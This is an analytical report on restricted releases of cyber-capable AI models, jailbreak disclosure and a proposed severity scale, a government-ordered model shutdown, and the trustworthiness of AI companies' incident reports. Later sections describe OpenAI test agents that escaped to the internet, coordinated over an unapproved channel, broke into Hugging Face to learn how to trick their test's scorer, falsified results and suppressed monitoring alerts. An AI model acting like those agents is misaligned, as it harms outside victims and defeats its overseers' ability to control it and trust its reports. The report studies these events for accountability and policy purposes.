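The best-known breach of a restricted release began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model and used it regularly afterwards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm in those statements that the access had happened.

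The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, which limited the harm. This may also explain why the access lasted, because monitoring designed to catch cyber misuse would be unlikely to flag other work. If the reports are right, the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so careful vetting of the Glasswing partners could not have prevented the breach. A developer needs to scrutinize its contractors and staff as closely as its customers.

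Honest users have also lost access. On 19 August 2026, several people wrote in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their approval for Daybreak Blue had disappeared without notice. One had passed verification on 11 August, and another had used the service for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, who would have to verify again.

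That also failed for some users. One described being rejected three times, after which the system allowed no more attempts. Another reported that support staff confirmed the technical issue but said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. People whose access was quickly restored had less reason to keep posting, so the thread probably makes the problem look worse than it was, but it still shows that some users had no working appeal. A defender who loses access during an attack could be worse off than one who never relied on the model.

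Other applicants had an easier time. A security researcher who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) triggered Anthropic's safeguards one morning in spring 2026, applied to the company's verification programme and received approval that afternoon.

Any check on applicants will admit some attackers, reject some defenders, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers, while the rest are defenders. A check that stops 95% of attackers and rejects 5% of defenders will admit 5 attackers and turn away 495 defenders. A stricter check that stops 99% of attackers but rejects 15% of defenders will admit 1 attacker and turn away 1,485 defenders. Whether the stricter check is better depends on how much damage four more attackers could do with the model. For Daybreak Blue it might be very little, but for a model that writes working exploits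 on request, it could be enough to justify the extra rejections. A good appeals process would reduce the harm done by a stricter check, because many of the rejected defenders could get in later.

### The case against a restricted release

Critics object that restricted access favours large companies. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and organisations outside the group spent two months lobbying to get in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with early access can improve its products before its competitors do. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the start, while smaller competitors had to use public models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that those models often refused legitimate security work.

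There is also a good reason to start with large companies. When Microsoft fixes Windows or Cisco fixes a router, every small hospital that installs the update benefits without using the model. Large companies can also repair the flaws they find. They fixed their own code quickly in 2026, while volunteers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by early November. But a hospital also has weaknesses that no supplier can fix, such as a badly configured network. To look for those, it needs its own access to the model or a security firm that has access. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most a thousandth of that number.

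The US government can also overrule a developer's decision to give foreign defenders access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos in June 2026, Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Developers also choose to exclude foreign bodies. In September, Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Three months earlier, Anthropic had listed safety testers among its priorities for access.

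These cases may make foreign governments doubt that they can rely on American models for their defence, and companies in those countries may hesitate to report flaws through a programme that could drop them. Microsoft's treatment of Chinese firms at least followed a published rule about reporting laws, but a European agency that loses access because of an American order can't do anything to qualify again.

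Some critics suspect that the caution is partly marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how good it is. Anthropic did get a lot of attention from Mythos, and free credits introduced the model to companies that could later pay for it. But the British institute's tests supported the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, and OpenAI adopted similar restrictions after its chief executive had criticised Anthropic's. A company can restrict a model because it is dangerous and still enjoy the publicity, so outside tests are better evidence about whether the restriction makes sense than guesses about the company's motives.

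### How long the head start lasts

A restricted release helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. The British institute's estimate was four to seven months. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

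If the gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model with similar skills would have been due between early October and early November 2026. The launch partners had that whole period to prepare, plus several weeks of use before the announcement. Organisations that joined in June had four to five months. A small company that gained access when the Cyber Verification Program expanded on 6 October had a month at most. The gap is a general estimate, and the makers of open-weight models could take longer to match a particular model. Each better closed model also gives defenders a new head start, but those who always join late will have the least time to prepare.

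Six months is enough time to find many flaws but leaves less time to repair them, because a maker may take the traditional 90 days to write a fix and users then have to install it. Spending on maintainers and updates may therefore add more protection in that time than admitting another hundred organisations to search for flaws. Anthropic has moved in this direction with a $35 million fund for patching and securing open-source software. The fund pays out in credits for Anthropic's models, which can help write patches but don't give volunteers an income while they review them.

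### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an open letter calling for wider access to AI for defence (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The AI search company Perplexity was also an early signatory (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). TechInformed reports that the number of signatories later passed 150 and included major banks and Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

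OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies to make AI tools usable by the operators of essential services. It calls on governments to pay for the defence of services that can't afford it and to expand trusted-access programmes faster. It also asks frontier developers to offer "responsible model access", funding, training and practical help.

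The letter gives no deadlines or sums of money. It recommends measuring progress by how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks, but doesn't assign anyone to collect those figures. Wang and colleagues were able to turn the 2023 White House commitments into yes-or-no tests, but a developer could sign this letter and change nothing without breaking a promise.

Some signatories were already spending money. OpenAI had committed $10 million in credits to defenders by April, and Anthropic had announced its open-source fund six days before the letter. But each company made its own decision and can change it next year. The signatories also did not agree on common rules for vetting. OpenAI does not have to accept a defender whom Anthropic has approved, and neither has to tell the other when it expels a member for misuse. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested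 that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but in October it moved the partners into the top tier of its own programme. The letter does not mention appeals, so it did not help the users who had lost Daybreak Blue eight days earlier.

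## What did the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 show about reporting a weakness?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for everyone because the US government had heard about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

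The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block any request that didn't look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. Anthropic called this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much wider than in any earlier release.

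Anthropic said at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that testers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

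### From Amazon's researchers to the Treasury

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its cloud division was a Glasswing partner. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give security help it was meant to refuse. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Up to this point, Amazon had followed the usual practice of telling the maker first.

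On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that the cyber capabilities of every leading model worried him, including other developers' models. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, so it may make the company's role look better than it was.

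On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw a national security threat, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The department then barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The German broadcaster DW reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had never used its export control powers against an AI model before.

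Between the release and the order, Anthropic had only about three days to receive Amazon's report, judge it and respond. The maker of ordinary software would have expected weeks. A jailbreak in a model that anyone can use may justify more haste, but the companies had no public rule for deciding when to involve the government. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement, described in *FMF Information-Sharing*, already covered jailbreaks. Developers had prepared to warn each other, but had done less to prepare for one of them taking a warning to a cabinet secretary.

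### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. The company had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which marks a supplier as a danger to the military's systems. Nolan reports that the dispute made the president's technology officials more hostile to the company. National security agencies were also growing uneasy as Anthropic gave Mythos to more companies.

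Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that the company made the request on 13 October. The designation still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

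Neither ruling concerned the export controls, so the California court's finding does not show that the shutdown was also retaliation. Senator Mark Warner raised that possibility in June, telling CyberScoop that some limits on exporting frontier models might be justified, but that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic cast doubt on its motives in this case. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, which is consistent with a real security concern. But it obtained commitments from the company at the same time, so it may have used the controls as leverage.

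The doubt itself matters to a company deciding whether to confide in officials. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it is a doubt about benevolence, or whether officials mean the company well. A company with a public quarrel of its own would have reason to expect the same treatment.

### The case for stopping the model

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too skilled at hacking for general release. Fable 5 was such a model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using those skills. Then a technically capable company with a large financial interest in Anthropic's success reported that it had got past them. Officials called their source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS, and they had also heard of jailbreaks from other researchers. They reasoned that if Americans could break the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

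Leaving a dangerous model running would also have been harder to reverse than stopping a safe one. Officials could restore access later, as they did, but nobody could take zero-days back from attackers who had already used the model to find them.

Officials could also object that Anthropic had not waited for a review. It released Fable 5 a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, which called for voluntary government checks before release. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it limited to approved customers around this time. However, agencies were still designing the checks on 9 June, so Anthropic broke no rule by releasing the model. The company also says it had worked with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the order.

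The government seems to have established little before acting, which is the weakest part of its case. At the time, Anthropic said it knew of only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", backed by "verbal evidence". "Verbal evidence" presumably describes what the government presented, since Amazon had already reported to Anthropic directly. The Commerce Department contains CAISI, whose staff test this kind of safeguard, but the public accounts don't show that anyone asked them to reproduce the finding before the order went out.

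### The case that it was ordinary defence

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle, read the research paper behind the dispute after Anthropic sent it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code containing publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that getting useful results took several manual steps. In her view, the model had helped find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, which defenders need it to do every day. She argues that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

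Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the commerce secretary to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and freely downloadable models could reproduce the results. The controls did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak products, which offered similar abilities. The signatories also complained that Fable 5 refused so much ordinary security work that people had joked about it on launch day.

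Most of these experts were judging a paper they had not seen. Moussouris believed she was the only outsider who had read it, and she says openly that her colleagues signed without reading it. Her long record makes her a credible witness, but she was a single reader chosen by Anthropic, so her assessment can't substitute for a neutral panel's.

Anthropic's own tests support her on the central fact. Many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. The eight included Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. So the particular help Amazon obtained gave attackers almost nothing new.

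Testing a jailbreak only on flaws that weaker models can find doesn't show whether it would also unlock the rarer skills that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique did not unlock them, and that Amazon had only reached into the safety margin. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In July the non-profit FAR.AI tried to break four leading models under identical conditions. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but that it got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI tested the improved version of Fable 5, so its result is weaker evidence about the version that Amazon broke.

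The shutdown took both models away from defenders, including Glasswing partners who had Mythos 5. Moussouris had seen export controls hinder defenders before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she spent years on the American team that negotiated exemptions. Controls meant for attackers can therefore also restrict people who report flaws, because they often need to send working evidence across a border.

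### What each side agreed to

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company also made four commitments:

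- to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws;
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

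DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, listed similar commitments, including a duty to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet them. In its own account, Anthropic mentions no government promise in return, such as a minimum notice period or a level of danger that would justify another order. The company asked for laws covering every frontier developer, and it has an obvious interest in not being the only one bound.

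Under the second commitment, a researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect the government to hear of it. That may please researchers who fear that the company will bury their reports, but it may worry those who live abroad or who see what happened to Amazon's finding as a reason to keep officials out. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May against information-sharing arrangements that trigger a duty to report, for much the same reason.

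The new classifier also hinders defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that the organisations needing the most help will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that every American developer now feels pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so the size of the loss is unknown.

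### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had argued about how dangerous a jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic began to draft a standard measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
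|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
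| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level if the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops before the addition and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

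Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the flaw in a widely used logging tool that the Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. Suppose that a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, and that no other tool could have found it then. The capability gain would be large, but the jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it worked only on that flaw. Its score for ease of weaponisation would depend on how much skilled prompting it took, and its score for discoverability on whether the finder had kept the method private. Reviewers could then raise the total, because the draft lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

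Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the rating is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the rating changes only because other tools can now find the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably get the lowest rating too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale's first rule is reasonable, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders, but readers may be suspicious because it settles its author's own dispute in the author's favour. The rating also depends heavily on which other models the assessor tries, and on whether a competitor's model counts as an available tool once someone has broken its safeguards. If it does, one company's weak safeguards would lower the ratings of jailbreaks at all the others.

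The discoverability axis could also give some researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public. This is sensible as a measure of present danger, but a researcher whose private warning has gone unanswered could make the developer treat the jailbreak as more urgent by publishing it.

#### Who should do the grading?

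Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to help build it. Their main objection is that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. The criteria are often unpublished, and developers like to boast that their models withstand outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria, appeals to an independent expert, and eventually an outside body that would grade every report and notify all affected companies at once. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and he says even his organisation has to argue with them about severity.

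Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the think tank CNAS proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and grade them. CNAS's scale, like Anthropic's, has four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's and cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked help is and how many people could obtain it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. This matters for hacking because an attack usually takes many steps.

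A government grader could have settled the Fable 5 dispute with evidence instead of phone calls, but Anthropic's reputation would then have depended on an administration it was fighting in court. An independent body would avoid both conflicts of interest, but it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks and have to earn everyone's trust from scratch.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft scale with the systems that security teams have used for two decades to rank software flaws. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates how bad a flaw is. Another estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and a third helps an organisation decide what to do. Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood in a single total. A very harmful jailbreak that few people could find could therefore get the same provisional level as a moderate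 one that everybody knows, even though they call for different responses.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system on 10 November. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. OpenAI and Meta belong to the Forum, so the proposal could reach developers that Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners. It is still a proposal, and a common scale will help only if different companies give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating.

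### Did anyone report less?

No public figures show whether companies or researchers reported fewer weaknesses after June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum does not publish how many reports its members exchange. Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as part of the settlement, so even a complete count of the reports received there could not be compared with an earlier period.

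The available evidence suggests that companies mostly kept reporting after the shutdown. Amazon later helped draft the severity scale, so its dispute with Anthropic did not end their cooperation. In August, OpenAI volunteered to officials that it planned to delay Astra. These large companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with one another and with officials, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a small developer or a lone researcher would act.

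Researchers gained a new reporting channel, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as unusually open. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. It offers no payment for reports. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons remained much more restrictive, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown.

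They also give several reasons why a researcher might stay silent, but most of these are older than the shutdown. Many developers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, and sometimes nobody replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Anthropic promised in June to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock, yet iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that a researcher complained in December that the company was ignoring his emails about a jailbreak that still worked. This is one person's account, and he may not have used a monitored channel. Still, he had kept reporting, and he complained about the company's silence without mentioning any fear that the government would overreact.

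The shutdown is more likely to deter some people from reporting a weakness than others. A researcher who tells only the developer has little new to fear for himself, but he may hesitate if he relies on the model for his own work and thinks a report could lead to its shutdown. A competitor might instead be tempted to exaggerate a finding, now that it has seen one conversation with a cabinet secretary take a rival's best product off the market. Amazon had no such motive, because it invests in Anthropic and sells its models, but the next company to contact the government might. Developers that expect exaggerated reports may let fewer outsiders test their models.

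A developer that finds a weakness in its own model has to weigh the risk of telling officials against the risk that they will hear of it from someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling them carries a 10% chance of a shutdown, and that the chance is 30% if they learn of the weakness elsewhere and conclude that the company hid it. If there is a 50% chance that they will find out anyway, silence carries a 15% risk of a shutdown, so telling them is safer. If there is only a 20% chance that they will find out, the risk from silence is 6%, and the company does better to say nothing. With these figures, telling officials is safer for the company when the chance that they will find out anyway is more than one in three.

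The shutdown may make developers quicker to report jailbreaks. Thousands of outsiders test a public model, so officials will probably hear about a serious jailbreak eventually, and Anthropic's experience showed what can happen when somebody else reports it first. But officials are unlikely to learn of a weakness that only insiders can see, such as an accident during training or a gap in the protection of a model's weights, unless the developer tells them. If the government might respond with a 90-minute deadline, the developer has a strong reason not to.

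## Why should anyone believe what an AI company reports about itself?

When a developer reports an attack or an accident, outsiders often have little to check the report against. The company keeps the logs, employs the witnesses and decides what to publish. It also gains more from some versions of events than from others. A developer that catches spies using its model looks vigilant, and one that reports its model doing something alarming may also be advertising how capable the model is. Government testers can measure what a model can do, but their tests don't show what happened during a particular incident.

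### A spying campaign without indicators

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to run a spying campaign with little human help. According to The Stack, the company listed large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that the hackers went after about 30 targets and got into a few of them, and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

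Many security specialists complained that they could not use the report, and one consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Investigators who write up an intrusion usually publish its technical indicators. Toby Murray explains in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that anyone who finds the same signs in their own records can infer that the same attackers were there too. Government agencies had recently published such evidence about other Chinese hackers, but Anthropic's report included none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques in the report were all off the shelf and that outsiders could validate little of it.

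Anthropic told some people more than it told the public. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. Those recipients may have had indicators they could use to search their own records for the attackers. A chemical company that was not among them could not do this, and readers could not learn whether the recipients agreed with Anthropic's account.

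Indicators would also have settled less than the critics implied. They can show that a campaign took place and who else it hit, but not how much of it an AI ran, because an attack from a given address looks much the same whether a person or a model chose each step. The evidence for the 80–90% figure that made the headlines was in Claude's conversation logs, which only Anthropic held. Someone outside the company would have had to read those logs to confirm the figure.

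Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could doubt the original figure, but only Anthropic could correct it. However, Anthropic also acknowledged in its full report that Claude often overstated its successes to the hackers and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have found passwords that turned out not to work. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left that out.

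### Hugging Face and OpenAI each hold half the evidence

Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in in July 2026, had its own records of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system drove from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

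| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI system had broken in; the culprit was unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI, privately to Hugging Face | Its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The same, to the public |
| Late July | Hugging Face, with OpenAI's help | A 23-page report on the attack |
| August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Related misbehaviour had begun in May and continued after 13 July |
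| 26 August | OpenAI | A technical report, including the warnings it had missed |

OpenAI says the break-in took place on 11–13 July and that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. That fits what people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*: OpenAI had no idea what its agents had done until Hugging Face published. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

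The two companies then needed each other's information, because Hugging Face could see which of its systems the agents had reached but not why, while OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning but could not see the damage from inside Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report but added only seven bullet points to its own account, promising more within weeks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made cooperation easier by announcing on 21 July that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, though his company had gone to the police days earlier.

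Readers needed both companies' accounts to understand the harm. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, which was true of its own customers. Hugging Face disclosed that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

OpenAI's August report also contained facts that Hugging Face could never have discovered. Agents had got onto the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were misbehaving, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down, tightened some controls and resumed the cyber tests two days later. The break-in followed within a week. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond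 earlier.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. It invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The original plan was a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data, and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team noted that theirs was incomplete (METR, 2026). Someone reading only a finished company report would not have known that anything was missing.

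Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke with OpenAI's staff. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved channel and that 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and a more persistent model that OpenAI had never intended to release accounted for most of the rest.

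The findings also changed the explanation of why it happened. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents came for the answers to their test. The transcripts showed that some did, but that the most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This matters to other laboratories because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to trick the scorer.

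Some agents had also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false results. The examples the team saw were easy to spot, and it found no sign that agents had altered the underlying record. Investigators of such an incident therefore have to check whether either the company or the model has tampered with the evidence.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 7 and 13 July. They could not assess the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. The earlier misbehaviour in training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. The team could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. Three people could not have read all the transcripts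 in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's other models to read them.

OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of the report's opening, states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI commented on the draft, and that the team made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, but like the government's testers, it depends on companies' goodwill to be invited again.

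The investigation provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's management. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not vouch for it, so the company's account of the missed warnings has no outside confirmation. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and having independent researchers investigate the root causes of the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and in few of them was there an outside organization to publish first, as Hugging Face did in this case.

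### 27 incidents or 80

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders changing how the company works.

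The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. No voluntary report had given the higher number. The state had subpoenaed the company on 30 September.

If the figures are right, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents. That doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the serious ones, since many of the rest may have been minor or repetitive, and the two counts may use different definitions of losing control. But readers of the detailed August report could easily have assumed it was complete, and they couldn't estimate from its candid account of one incident how many others there were.

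OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he points to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers will notice that OpenAI's voluntary admission became part of a case against it.

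### Three dismissals

Employees can sometimes correct a company's account of itself, since they see what it leaves out. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, whom it accused of violating its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

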